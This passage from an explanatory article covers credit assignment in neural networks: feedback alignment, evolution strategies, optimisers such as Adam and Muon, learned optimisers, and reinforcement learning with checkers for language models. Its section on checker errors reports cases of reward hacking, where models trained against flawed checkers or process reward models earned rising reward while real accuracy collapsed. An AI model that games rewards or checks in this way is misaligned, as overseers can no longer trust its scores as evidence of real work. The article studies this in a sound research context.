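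The gradient hardly depends on which secret subset defines the parity rule. Two different parity rules agree on exactly half of all inputs, so they are uncorrelated, and a function can't correlate strongly with many rules that are uncorrelated with each other. If the labels are +1 and −1, the squares of the function's correlations with all the rules add up to no more than its own average square. With 2³⁰ rules, the average share is at most about a billionth of that total. The variance of the gradient from one secret subset to another is therefore of the order of one in a billion, whatever the design of the network. A gradient estimated from a batch also has random error, and the batch would need something like a billion examples before the signal stood out from that error.

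As with a vanishing gradient, backpropagation computes the gradient correctly here, because the loss really is almost flat. The examples contain enough information to identify the secret subset, but averaging their slopes destroys that information. Each example amounts to one linear equation in arithmetic modulo 2, so a program that solves such equations can usually find the subset from a few dozen examples.

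*Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak et al., 2022) studied an easier version in which the secret subset is small. If it has three positions out of 30, there are only 4,060 possibilities, and the same argument gives a limit of about one in four thousand instead of one in a billion. Ordinary networks did learn such rules. The loss stayed flat for a long time and then dropped suddenly, but Barak and colleagues found that the network was making progress during the flat period rather than searching at random. The gradient was slightly different for the relevant positions from the start, and these differences built up in the weights long before they showed in the loss. Others have found much the same in networks that learn arithmetic. The 2017 argument still holds for large secret subsets, but this result shows that a gradient too weak to lower the loss noticeably can still push the weights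 in a useful direction.

### How wrong the backward pass can be

For a small step of a given length, the fall in the loss is proportional to the cosine of the angle between the step and the direction of steepest descent. A step at 60 degrees to that direction reduces the loss half as much as a step directly along it, and a step at 80 degrees still achieves 17%. The benefit disappears at 90 degrees, and beyond that the loss rises. The slopes of individual weights can therefore contain large errors without stopping the step from reducing the loss.

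Neuroscientists had a reason to study how inaccurate the credit can be. Backpropagation reuses the forward weights in its backward pass, but connections in the brain mostly run one way, with no known means of copying their strengths into a separate return path. Feedback alignment avoids the need for copying. It runs the ordinary backward pass but replaces each forward weight in the formula for the error signal with a random number that stays fixed throughout training. The credit that hidden units receive is therefore wrong at the start.

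The method works because the forward weights adapt to the random feedback weights. Clark, Abbott and Chung (2021), in *Credit Assignment Through Broadcasting a Global Error Vector*, attribute its success to this partial alignment. A small example shows how the alignment can arise. Suppose a network has an input of 1, a target of 1, and two hidden units that pass on their totals unchanged. All its forward weights start at 0, and the step size is 0.1. The random feedback weights are 1 for one hidden unit and −0.5 for the other.

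The output is 0, so the shortfall is 1. The first update changes the hidden units' input weights by 0.1 and −0.05, in proportion to the feedback numbers. The output weights don't change yet, because the hidden units output 0. On the next step, the hidden units output 0.1 and −0.05, and the output weights change by 0.1 times those amounts, to 0.01 and −0.005. The output weights are now in the same ratio as the feedback numbers, 1 to −0.5, so from here on the feedback pushes each hidden unit in the direction that reduces the error. Exact backpropagation would never have changed any weight in this network, because when every weight is 0, every slope is 0 too.

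In larger networks the alignment is only partial. Clark and colleagues note that the correct sign for a hidden unit's error signal can depend on fine details of the weights above it. If a network confidently mistakes a cow for a horse, the correct sign depends on whether the unit contributes more to "horse" than to "cow", and random feedback can easily get that wrong. A variant called direct feedback alignment, which sends the output error straight to every hidden layer through random weights, performs nearly as well as backpropagation in some modern designs but worse in many others. It also fails to train convolutional layers, which are standard in image networks and reuse one small set of weights across an entire image.

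Getting the signs right seems to matter more than getting the sizes right. Etter (2025), in *The brain as a blueprint*, describes a method called sign symmetry, in which the feedback weights share only the signs of the forward weights. On ImageNet, a large and difficult photo dataset, it came close to backpropagation's accuracy in some cases. Clark and colleagues designed networks in which a single error signal, broadcast unchanged to every hidden unit, always gives an update with the same sign as the true gradient. To do this, they made each unit output a list of numbers, one for every class, and allowed no negative weights above the first layer. Although the updates in the layer just below the output began about 45 degrees from the gradient, the networks did about as well as with backpropagation, and the method could train their convolutional layers.

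Ziyin, Chuang and Poggio (2025), in *Heterosynaptic Circuits Are Universal Gradient Machines*, argue that we should expect such results. They consider rules in which a unit receives an input signal and a feedback signal at different times, and each update multiplies the two. According to their theory, once one set of connections has settled, the feedback becomes a distorted version of the gradient. The distortion may push a unit in a direction that increases the loss, so the theory also requires a condition that keeps the units' directions consistent.

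They tested the idea on units with a staircase-shaped activation function, which defeats ordinary backpropagation for the same reason that hard thresholds did in the 1960s. SGD could train only the last layer, but their rule trained the whole network and performed nearly as well as possible when the staircase had about four steps per unit of input. Its updates came to resemble the gradient of a similar network with smooth units. So a learning rule can follow something like a gradient that nobody derived, even where the exact gradient is useless.

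### Training with no backward pass

Evolution strategies don't use a backward pass. The program makes many copies of the network, adds different random noise to all of each copy's weights, and runs every copy on the task. It then moves the original weights towards the noise in the copies that scored well and away from the noise in those that scored badly. It uses only each copy's score and never calculates how any single weight or unit affected that score.

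A random change to the weights almost always leads slightly uphill or downhill, and the program can use the scores to tell which and move downhill. In a network with n weights, an update based on k randomly changed copies typically has a cosine of about √(k/n) with the true downhill direction. For 30 copies of a model with 8 billion weights, the cosine is about 0.00006. That puts the update within a hundredth of a degree of a right angle to the true downhill direction, so by this measure it is almost entirely noise.

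Yet the method can train models of that size. Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, used it to fine-tune (further train) all the weights of already working language models with up to 8 billion weights, using about 30 copies per step. On Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, the models scored higher after this training than after reinforcement learning, the usual method for this kind of task.

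The curvature of the loss helps to explain how such a noisy update can work. Where the loss is flat, moving perpendicular to the gradient does not raise it. If the loss curved equally in all n directions, an update based on one random direction would have to be about n times smaller than an exact gradient step, or the perpendicular movement would raise the loss more than the downhill movement lowered it. If the loss curves appreciably in only a few hundred directions, the update has to be only a few hundred times smaller, however many weights the model has. A model that has already learned a great deal may well be in such a region, at least for the current task.

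The sideways movement may still do damage that the score doesn't measure. *Evolutionary Strategies Lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) found that the method came close to reinforcement learning on mathematics and reasoning problems, but the models lost earlier abilities as training continued. The updates were also much larger overall than those from reinforcement learning and spread over more of the weights. One would expect this if directions that are flat for one task are steep for another.

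Useful training doesn't require an accurate gradient. The updates must correlate positively with the true downhill direction on average, and they must be small enough that curvature doesn't cancel the gain. A falling loss is therefore weak evidence that the training procedure correctly identified which weights mattered. Feedback alignment can lower the loss with error signals of the wrong size and sometimes the wrong sign, and evolution strategies can lower it with no error signals for the hidden units.

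## What does an optimiser know beyond the current gradient?

A gradient gives the slopes of the loss on one batch, at one setting of the weights. It contains no information about earlier batches, how fast the slopes change, or how the weights affect one another. Most optimisers recover some of this information by keeping a few numbers from step to step, and they differ mainly in which numbers they keep.

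### What each rule stores

SGD (stochastic gradient descent) stores nothing. For a weight w with slope g and a step size η, its rule is

w ← w − η · g.

Momentum adds one stored number per weight, a decaying total of past slopes:

m ← β · m + g, then w ← w − η · m.

With the common setting β = 0.9, m builds up to 10 for a weight whose slope is 1 at every step. If the slope alternates between 1 and −1, as it does when a weight swings across a valley, the size of m settles at about 0.53. The first weight then moves about 19 times as far per step as the second, although their slopes are the same size.

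Adam stores two numbers per weight, a running average of the slope and a running average of its square:

m ← β₁ · m + (1 − β₁) · g,
v ← β₂ · v + (1 − β₂) · g²,
w ← w − η · m / √v.

In practice, Adam also corrects both averages for starting at zero, and adds a tiny constant to √v to avoid dividing by zero. Suppose one weight has a steady slope of 0.001 and another a steady slope of 10. For both, m / √v is about 1, so each weight moves by about η, whereas SGD would move the second 10,000 times as far as the first. Adam's steps get shorter when the slope is inconsistent. If the slope alternates between 10 and −10 and β₁ is 0.9, m is about a twentieth of √v, so the step is about a twentieth of η. AdamW, the variant most people use for language models, also shrinks every weight slightly at each step.

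Adam still treats each weight separately, which can go wrong when weights do the same job. Suppose a network's output is a + b, both weights are 0, and the target is 1. Each slope is −1. With a step size of 1, raising either weight by 1 would be exactly right, but raising both gives an output of 2, which is just as wrong as before. To avoid this, the optimiser needs to know that moving a changes the slope for b. Natural-gradient methods use a matrix F, the Fisher information, which measures how much the network's predictions change when the weights move together:

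w ← w − η · F⁻¹ · g.

In this example every entry of F is 1, and the off-diagonal entries record the overlap between a and b. With a tiny constant added to the diagonal to make F invertible, the rule raises each weight by 0.5, and the output is right. This partly answers Minsky's objection about interdependent decisions, but it takes a lot of memory and computation, because F has a trillion entries for a layer with a million weights.

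Shampoo makes do with two smaller matrices per layer. If G is the layer's grid of slopes, it accumulates L ← L + GGᵀ and R ← R + GᵀG, which record how the slopes vary together across the layer's outputs and across its inputs. The update is

W ← W − η · L^(−1/4) · G · R^(−1/4).

Muon also treats a layer's weights as a grid. Any grid of numbers is a sum of patterns, each linking one combination of inputs to one combination of outputs, and the strength of a pattern is its singular value. Muon keeps a momentum grid M, splits it into its patterns, M = UΣVᵀ, where Σ holds the singular values, and then discards Σ:

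W ← W − η · UVᵀ.

Every pattern in the update therefore has a strength of 1. If the singular values of M are 10 and 0.1, for example, both become 1. In practice the values are only about 1, because Muon uses a quick approximation. Ruan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam*, report that developers of large language models now use Muon in production-scale training runs.

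Two small grids of slopes show how Muon differs from Adam. The first has rows (10, 0) and (0, 0.1). Its singular values are 10 and 0.1, and each pattern involves only one weight. If the slopes stay steady, Adam and Muon both move those two weights by equal amounts. The second has rows (5.05, 4.95) and (4.95, 5.05). Its singular values are the same, but each pattern involves all four weights. Adam gives all four the same step, so the weaker pattern disappears from the update. Muon keeps both patterns at equal strength.

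### One rule under several measures of distance

Slopes predict the loss well only for small moves, so every rule needs some limit on how far it moves. Bernstein and Newhouse (2024), in *Old Optimizer, New Norm*, show that several of these rules are the same rule with different definitions of "far". Each picks the change Δw that minimises

g · Δw + (λ/2) · ‖Δw‖².

The first term is the change in the loss predicted from the slopes. The second penalises large moves, where λ sets the strength of the penalty and ‖Δw‖ is the size of the move under a chosen measure, or norm. The result is called steepest descent under that norm.

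Suppose the loss has slopes of 3 and 4 with respect to two weights. If the size of a move is its straight-line distance, the best move of size 1 is (−0.6, −0.8), with a predicted fall in the loss of 5. SGD moves in this direction. If size is instead the largest change in any single weight, the best move of size 1 is (−1, −1), with a predicted fall of 7. Adam takes this step when its averaging is switched off, since g / √g² is the sign of g. With its accumulation switched off, Shampoo's update reduces to UVᵀ, where UΣVᵀ is the singular value decomposition of a layer's gradient. Muon without momentum gives the same update. This is steepest descent under the spectral norm, which measures the most that the change to a layer's weights can stretch any input.

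| Optimiser | What it carries between steps | Stored numbers for a million-weight layer | Measure of distance, without averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | Nothing | 0 | Straight-line distance |
| Momentum | Decaying total of slopes | 1 million | Straight-line distance |
| Adam | Averages of slopes and squared slopes | 2 million | Largest change in one weight |
| Natural gradient, in full | Estimate of how weights jointly affect predictions | 1 trillion | Change in the network's predictions |
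| Shampoo | Two matrices of products of slopes | 2 million | Spectral norm |
| Muon | Decaying total of slopes | 1 million | Spectral norm |

Bernstein and Newhouse give some justification for the spectral norm. They prove that, for a linear model with a squared-error loss, the loss after a step can't exceed the loss predicted from the gradient by more than a fixed multiple of the step's squared spectral norm. A spectral step minimises this upper bound. But they leave open exactly what the averaging contributes, and every optimiser people use does some averaging. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) also point out, in *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning*, that the theory doesn't explain why the spectral norm should work better than Adam's norm.

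For Adam, Shampoo and Muon, a person chooses the measure of distance before training begins, and the data doesn't change it. The optimiser's stored numbers do depend on the data, but only through the gradients, so two unrelated training sets that produced the same sequence of gradients would leave Adam in the same state. Older gradients also count for less, and with β = 0.9 one from 50 steps ago has about 0.5% of the weight of the newest.

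Slope statistics can still reflect the data indirectly. In a language model, the weights that represent a rare word have a slope of zero at most steps, so Adam's v for them tends to be small. Someone who knew which weights belonged to which word could estimate word frequencies from v, but Adam only divides by the square root of v.

### How the choice of optimiser changes the result

An optimiser can affect how much a network learns about grass and about cows without distinguishing between them. The toy cow scorer's first update, a plain SGD step, left an empty meadow scoring 0.27 and a cow on a beach scoring 0.235. With the same photograph, label, gradient and step size of 0.1, Adam's first step raises both weights from 0.2 to 0.3, so both pictures score 0.30.

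Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025) argue in *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This* that the update rule can affect which solution training reaches, since a neural network's loss has many low points. They say that changing the rule alters the credit assignment that determines "which weights get blamed for what part of the loss". They suggest choosing an optimiser for the kind of solution it reaches as well as for its speed. For example, a rule that multiplies each slope by the size of its weight moves a weight of 0.01 only a hundredth as far as a weight of 1 with the same slope, so small weights tend to stay small, and people can delete many of them afterwards with little harm.

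The best-studied difference concerns rare associations. Wang and colleagues trained a language model with 160 million weights on web text. After 10,000 steps, its loss was 3.92 with Adam throughout, and 3.57 with Muon on the attention layers, which pass information between words, and the feed-forward layers, which process each word separately. Using Muon only on the matrices that select which words to attend to reduced the loss to just 3.89. Using it only on the feed-forward layers and the matrices that determine what attention passes on reduced the loss to 3.59, nearly the whole benefit. Earlier research had identified these layers and matrices as the parts that store facts.

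To test whether Muon specifically helps with rare facts, the team trained a model of the same size on invented biographies of more than 200,000 people. A few people appeared very often and most appeared rarely. All the optimisers soon reached near-perfect accuracy on the people who appeared often. Muon did much better than Adam on those who appeared rarely, and Adam did better than SGD with momentum.

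Wang and colleagues explain this with a one-layer model that stores each fact as a pattern in its weight grid. A fact that appears often produces a pattern with a large singular value, so plain gradient descent learns it first. Muon sets all the singular values to 1, so common facts lose this advantage. They prove that by the time the best-learned fact is nearly certain, Muon has learned the worst one almost as well. Under one step of gradient descent, the probability of the worst-learned fact goes to zero as the number of facts grows. Adam can match Muon or do far worse, depending on whether different facts share weights, as in the two small grids above. The proof assumes that the facts' representations are at right angles to one another, which they found nearly true in one version of Llama 3.

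*Same Architecture, Different Capacity* (2026) also finds that AdamW is especially weak on rare tokens, but that the largest gain from switching to Muon came on tokens of medium frequency.

Treating all patterns equally is a disadvantage when the task is to find one rule behind many cases. Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, gave a network seven kinds of input and seven kinds of output, with the same simple mapping between every pair. They trained it on only 14 of the 49 pairs. SGD and a simplified Muon both fitted those 14 perfectly. The network trained with SGD also gave the right answers on the other 35, because it had learned a single shared mapping. The one trained with the simplified Muon had memorised the pairs separately and generalised poorly.

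Dragutinović and colleagues found something similar in a two-layer transformer, a small version of the usual design for language models. It learned to count around a cycle of eight numbers in steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 and −3. When trained with SGD, it could also count in steps of −2 nearly as well as in steps of 2, without having seen an example, but when trained with Muon it did this badly. In simplified networks, gradient descent learns one pattern at a time, strongest first, whereas Muon learns them all at once. They suggest that the slower, sequential learning works as a kind of curriculum, in which the network tries simple shared solutions before complicated ones.

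The same difference affects which cue a network relies on. In another of their experiments, each image of a handwritten digit also contained one bright pixel whose position indicated the digit. When they moved the pixel to the position for a different digit, the SGD network's predictions mostly matched the handwritten digit, while the Muon network's mostly matched the pixel. But when they trained on images with a brighter pixel, Muon did better than SGD at recognising digits without the pixel. So neither optimiser is better at ignoring misleading cues in general. These are all toy tasks, and SGD currently trains large language models too badly to be a practical alternative for them.

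Muon does better in larger tests. Ruan and colleagues trained two image networks of 11 and 22 million weights and two language models of 124 and 354 million, then tested them on corrupted inputs and on new tasks. The models trained with Muon were consistently more robust and adapted better than those trained with Adam or, in the image tests, with SGD. This is consistent with the toy results, because handling a blurred photograph requires many separate cues, while counting in an unseen step size requires one compact rule.

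*Optimizer-Model Consistency* (Liu, Wang and Zhang, 2026) compares Muon with AdamW on GPT-2, a small language model. Muon gave a lower loss after the initial training, 2.974 against 3.010. But the model could lose this advantage when the researchers also used Muon to fine-tune it on mathematics. A synthetic experiment suggested that Muon tends towards rote memorisation, which matters more when there are few examples to learn from.

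Liu and colleagues also found that a model forgot less during fine-tuning, for the same gain on the new task, if it was fine-tuned with the same optimiser that first trained it. For GPT-2, this held whether that optimiser was AdamW or Muon. It also held for AdamW on a Llama 2 model with 7 billion weights, though the team had no Muon-trained model of that size to compare. They propose that the first optimiser shapes the curvature of the loss around the finished model, and that updates of the same kind fit that curvature best. The optimiser also affects how evenly a layer's strength is spread over its patterns. A common measure of this is the stable rank, which is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. It averaged 66 in the AdamW model and 115 in the Muon model.

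Shampoo's effect is less clear. Pascanu and colleagues trained small networks on three scrambled versions of the MNIST digits in turn, using the same ten random starts for every optimiser. Shampoo forgot less than SGD or AdamW, and its internal representations occupied fewer dimensions. But in experiments by Ruan and colleagues, Muon, which is mathematically close to Shampoo, spread information over more dimensions. Shampoo's accumulated matrices, the size of the networks or the tasks could explain the difference. Pascanu and colleagues present their results as closer to thought experiments than to a method.

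Theory also supports a link between the measure of distance and the final solution. *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026) studies the margin, which is how clearly a network separates the right answer from the wrong ones, relative to the size of its weights. Gradient descent tends to maximise the margin when weight size is measured as straight-line distance from zero, while an idealised Adam tends to maximise it when size is measured by the largest weight.

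### Optimisers that are themselves neural networks

Researchers have also trained neural networks to act as optimisers. In this "meta-training", the learned optimiser trains many small networks, and an outer procedure adjusts the optimiser's own weights so that those networks reach a lower loss. Nobody specifies what the optimiser should store, so it could in principle learn to store something richer than averages of gradients.

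Maheswaranathan, Sussillo and colleagues (2020), in *Reverse engineering learned optimizers reveals known and novel mechanisms*, studied how some of these work. Their optimiser was a recurrent network, which keeps an internal state from one step to the next. It ran separately for each weight, and its only input was that weight's slope. They trained one on each of four tasks, from straight-line fitting to an MNIST classifier with 82,250 weights. Each had a lower average loss over training than momentum, Adam and the related RMSProp, even after the team had tuned those three by trying 2,500 settings for each task.

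To find out how, they froze the internal state, fed in a range of slopes and plotted the resulting steps. They also looked for states where the network settles down, near which its behaviour is almost linear and easier to analyse. The mechanisms they found were mostly familiar:

- Momentum appeared as a slowly decaying direction in the internal state, which shifted every step up or down. In some cases its rate of decay exactly matched the best setting for ordinary momentum.
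- The step levelled off for very large slopes, a soft version of a standard safeguard called gradient clipping.
- On two tasks, the internal state drifted along a fixed path even with no input, and this changed the step size over time. It amounted to a built-in learning-rate schedule.
- After a run of large slopes the optimiser took smaller steps, much as RMSProp does, but through a different mechanism.

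The MNIST optimiser also used different step sizes for different layers, perhaps because their slopes differed in size. Maheswaranathan and colleagues stress that this finding is only a correlation.

The built-in schedule contains information that the current run's gradients don't. Meta-training fitted the schedule to how long such tasks usually take and when smaller steps help. This is knowledge about how losses behave across a family of tasks, not about what the data mean.

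Later learned optimisers receive more information. VeLO (Metz, Harrison and colleagues, 2022) has one network for each grid of weights, which generates a smaller network that updates the individual weights. According to *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?* (2023), the user has to enter the planned number of steps so that VeLO can estimate how much training remains. VeLO also receives the current loss. Metz and colleagues report that it was over 16 times faster than Adam with a tuned step size on more than 14% of their test tasks. Meta-training took 4,000 TPU-months (a TPU is a Google AI chip), and VeLO still failed on models with more than 600 million weights.

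VeLO may have failed because it had learned too much about its training tasks. Harrison, Metz and Sohl-Dickstein (2022), in *A Closer Look at Learned Optimization*, had already found that learned optimisers often struggle on tasks unlike those they trained on. A much simpler design has since generalised better. Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky (2026), in *Celo2*, meta-trained a small network on running statistics of the gradients for 4.5 GPU-hours, using four image datasets shrunk to 8 by 8 pixels. They left the overall step size to the user and passed the network's output through Muon's equalising step. The resulting optimiser trained a language model with 1.3 billion weights, a million times larger than anything in its meta-training, and outperformed both AdamW and VeLO. It also matched a well-tuned AdamW at training networks to play Atari games.

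Celo2's rule had only trained classifiers of tiny pictures, so it can't contain a model of language, and whatever it learned must concern how slopes behave in neural networks generally. VeLO is a less clear case because it is far larger and was trained on thousands of tasks. Sobotka, Šimánek and Vašata (2023) write in *Investigation into the Training Dynamics of Learned Optimizers* that the inner workings of learned optimisers are not yet fully understood. VeLO could have learned to recognise types of task from their slopes and loss curves, but it receives no photographs or text, so it would have to infer anything about their content from those same signals.

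## How is credit assigned when only the final outcome is scored?

Backpropagation needs a loss with a slope, but when a language model works on a mathematics problem, the only feedback may come from a program that compares the final answer with an answer key. The program returns 1 or 0, which has no slope, and only after the model has written thousands of tokens. As in Minsky's chess problem, credit for one final result has to be divided among many steps. Andrej Karpathy described learning from so little feedback as "sucking supervision through a straw", a phrase quoted in *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire.

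### From a score to a gradient

Reinforcement learning gets around the missing slope by trial and error. The model writes an answer, sampling one token at a time from its probabilities. A checker gives the answer a score, called the reward. The training program then raises the probability of the tokens in answers that scored well and lowers it for tokens in answers that scored badly. When the checker is a program, such as one that compares answers to an answer key, researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR.

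The goal is to raise the average reward, J = Σ p(y) · r(y), where the sum runs over every possible answer y, p(y) is the probability that the model writes it, and r(y) is its reward. The reward for a given answer is fixed, so the network's weights affect J only through the probabilities. If ∇ stands for the gradient, then ∇J = Σ r(y) · ∇p(y). Nobody can list every possible answer, but calculus gives ∇p = p · ∇log p, which turns the sum into an average over answers that the model itself writes:

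∇J = average of r(y) · ∇log p(y).

The log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, each given the text before it. So

∇J = average of r(y) · Σ ∇log p(token | earlier text).

This method is called the policy gradient, where "policy" means the model as a rule for choosing actions. Backpropagation computes ∇log p for each token, as in ordinary language-model training, and the reward only multiplies the result. The calculation doesn't use the reward's slope, so any program can serve as the checker. Whether a trained model also comes to aim at reward is a separate question.

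In practice, programs subtract a number b, called the baseline, from every reward. This leaves the average update unchanged as long as b doesn't depend on the answer. The average of ∇log p(y) is Σ ∇p(y), the slope of the total probability of all answers, which is zero because that total is always 1.

Subtracting the baseline from the reward reduces noise. Suppose a model answers a question with a single token, which is right with probability 0.2, and one weight sets that probability through a sigmoid. Then ∇log p is 0.8 for the right token and −0.2 for the wrong one. If the checker gives 101 for a right answer and 100 for a wrong one, then without a baseline a right answer pushes the weight by 80.8 and a wrong answer pushes it by −20. The average push is 0.16, which is correct, but each push is more than a hundred times larger than that, and most point the wrong way. With a baseline of 100.2,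 the average reward, the pushes are 0.64 and 0.04. They still average 0.16, and both point the right way.

### One score for every token

The baseline has to come from somewhere. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, takes it from other answers to the same question. The model writes a group of answers, and each one gets the credit

A = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

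An answer's advantage, A, is its reward minus the mean reward, divided by the standard deviation of the rewards. If a model writes four answers and only the first is right, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. Their mean is 0.25 and their standard deviation is 0.433. The right answer's advantage is 0.75 / 0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong answer's is −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58.

Every token in an answer gets that answer's advantage. If the right answer contained a mistaken step that a later line corrected, the mistaken step still gets +1.73. A sound opening step in one of the wrong answers gets −0.58.

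Tokens that receive equal credit can still change in probability by different amounts. The model gives each possible next token a score, then converts the scores into probabilities. For a token with probability p, the slope of its log-probability with respect to its own score is 1 − p. This slope is 0.01 for a token with probability 0.99 and 0.8 for one with probability 0.2, so the push is strongest where the model could easily have written something else.

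*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of checker errors, points out that a group in which every answer gets the same reward produces no gradient. If a model solves a problem one time in five, a group of four answers will all fail 41% of the time, and the problem then contributes nothing to the update. Dividing by the standard deviation makes rare successes count for more, so one right answer among sixteen has an advantage of +3.87.

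This crude sharing matters more as answers get longer. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment in language models, reports that solutions run from about 500 tokens for easy problems to more than 30,000 for hard competition problems. Agents that use tools over many turns write far more. In one software-engineering setup, they averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens, and one bad command near the start could give every good command after it a negative advantage. Zhang considers equal credit a rough approximation, but one that works for shorter answers.

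### Right on average, noisy in any sample

The repaired mistake gets the wrong credit in that one answer, but not on average. Suppose the model makes the mistake half the time at one point in a solution, and then succeeds 20% of the time after the mistake and 60% of the time after the correct step. The average success rate is 40%, so before any division by the standard deviation, the average credit is −0.2 for the mistake and +0.2 for the correct step. Lucky repairs raise the mistake's probability, but failures lower it more often.

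By the same reasoning, a token that doesn't affect the reward gets no net credit. Suppose a model opens half its answers with "So" and half with "Well", and the choice has no effect on the rest of the answer. Rewards are then equally common after either word, so the updates favouring each word cancel out in the long run.

These accidental credits don't cancel in a single group. If two of the four answers open with "So", including the right one, "So" gets a total of 1.73 − 0.58 = +1.15 and "Well" gets −1.15. The next group may reverse this. After 100 such groups, the accidental credit for one of the words is typically about 11.5 in either direction, whereas a word that determined success every time would have a total of 115. The useful signal grows in proportion to the number of groups, while the noise grows with the square root of that number. In a solution of 20,000 tokens, most of the tokens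 may be like "So" and "Well". The basic method also has no way to undo an accidental change, so a word that has become more probable by luck appears more often from then on.

Checker errors weaken the signal. If the checker accepts a wrong answer with probability a and rejects a right one with probability b, the average difference in reward between right and wrong answers shrinks from 1 to 1 − a − b, so flipping 40% of the rewards leaves a fifth of the signal. Gupta and Joshi report an experiment in which the Qwen2.5-7B language model still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on a mathematics test when the rewards for 40% of questions were flipped. With clean rewards it reached 75.9%. Learning stopped at 50%, where the formula gives zero. A Llama model of similar size collapsed at 30%, which the formula doesn't predict.

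Checker errors that follow a pattern are more dangerous than random ones. In another experiment in the survey, the checker wrongly accepted any answer containing the word "python", and the share of correct answers fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. The policy gradient had worked as intended, because answers containing the word did receive reward.

### Attempts at finer credit

If the training program could estimate a half-finished answer's chance of success, it could credit each step with the change in that chance. Suppose the chance is 0.4 before the mistaken step, 0.1 after it and 0.9 after the repair. The mistake then gets −0.3 and the repair +0.8, even though both belong to the same successful answer.

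A value function, or critic, is a network that predicts these chances. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the method GRPO simplifies, trains one alongside the model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that this requires keeping an extra set of model weights in memory. The critic is also hard to train, according to *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025), because usually only the last token receives a reward. Training the critic is therefore a credit assignment problem too, since it has to learn from final scores which half-finished answers were promising. If its prediction is wrong at some step, the model gets the wrong training signal for that step.

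The program can also estimate the chance of success directly by stopping at a given step, having the model finish the answer several times, and counting the successes. This needs no critic, but it takes a lot of compute and is imprecise. With eight continuations from each point and a true success rate near one half, the estimated change between two points has a standard error of about 0.25, nearly as large as the −0.3 change at the mistake. Checking an answer at ten points takes 80 extra continuations.

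Zhang sees a more basic obstacle for agents. A fair comparison of two actions requires restoring the same situation before each, but an agent may have changed a website or database that nobody can reset. Logs of past runs cannot always replace this comparison. Suppose an agent always uses one tool under one hidden condition of a website and a second tool under another, and it always succeeds. The first tool might work under both conditions and the second only where the agent used it, or the reverse. The logs would be identical either way, so no method that uses only the logs can determine which tool deserves more credit.

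Process reward models take a different approach and score the quality of each written step. A person or another model first labels many example steps as good or bad, and a network learns to imitate the labels. The results in Gupta and Joshi's survey are discouraging:

- About 20% of the labels in PRM800K, a dataset of rated solution steps, are wrong.
- After GRPO training against one such model, 43% of the gain in reward disappeared when researchers rephrased the answers, so much of it had come from wording.
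- When another team used a process reward model to score whole answers, a small model's accuracy on school-level problems fell from 71.1% to 31.2% while its reward kept rising.
- A process reward model that stays fixed also loses accuracy during training, because the model it scores begins to write differently.

Token-level methods use the model's own probabilities to estimate which tokens are important. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares how improbable an agent's words were at each step with the average over the whole task, and uses the result to weight two existing estimates of the step's credit. This adds almost no computation, because the program has already recorded the probabilities. But improbability is only a proxy for importance. An agent that confidently misreads a file may fail the whole task at a step where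 its words were probable. *DTCA* (2026) uses a related signal for diffusion language models, which fill in masked words over several passes instead of writing from left to right. It credits a token according to how much the model's confidence increases once that token is in place, though the model can also become more confident in a wrong answer.

Zhang's survey includes 56 methods for assigning finer-grained credit, published between January 2024 and July 2026, and doesn't rank them because their experiments differ too much. Zhang considers critics, process reward models and similar judges to be predictions or proxies until someone checks them against what happens when a step is changed.

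### Training on coin flips

If the reward is a coin flip, the formula for checker errors gives a signal of zero. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a model on coin-flip rewards, and its mathematics scores still rose by more than 20 percentage points.

The model was Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 7-billion-weight language model that Alibaba had specialised for mathematics. The team trained it with GRPO for 300 steps, using 16 answers per question, and changed only the reward rule. They tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems on which it had scored 49.4% before training.

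| Reward | What earned a 1 | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| True answers | Matching the answer key | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | Matching the untrained model's most common answer out of 64 | 27.1 |
| One example | Matching the key, with a single training problem | 26.0 |
| Wrong answers | Matching an answer known to be wrong | 24.1 |
| Random | A coin flip | 21.4 |
| Format | Putting any answer in a box | 13.8 |

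Rewarding 70%, 30% or even 0.1% of answers at random eventually gave gains of 15 to 20 points, though at different speeds. Rewarding no answers had no effect, as expected from the formula for the advantage. On the 2024 problems of AIME, a harder competition, random rewards added 10.2 points and rewards based on the true answers added 15.3. On the 2025 problems, written after the model's training data ended, rewards based on the true answers did clearly better, and the other rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

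When Shao and colleagues repeated the training on eight more models, the effect mostly disappeared outside the Qwen family. The general-purpose Qwen2.5 models improved with every reward except, in some cases, the random one. The OLMo models, from the Allen Institute for AI, improved substantially only when the reward was based on true answers. Meta's Llama models gained little from spurious rewards and often got worse.

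Wrong answers are the easier case to explain. The team suggests that many of them were close to the truth, so the model still needed mostly correct reasoning to match one. They also suggest that it had to finish with a readable answer to match anything.

When training on random rewards raises a model's scores, the improvement doesn't come from information in the reward. The advantages in a group always add up to zero, and a coin flip is as likely to favour one answer as another, so the expected advantage of every answer is zero. Even if most of the rewarded answers happened to be right, that wouldn't explain the improvement, because most of the penalised answers would have been right too.

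### A habit the model already had

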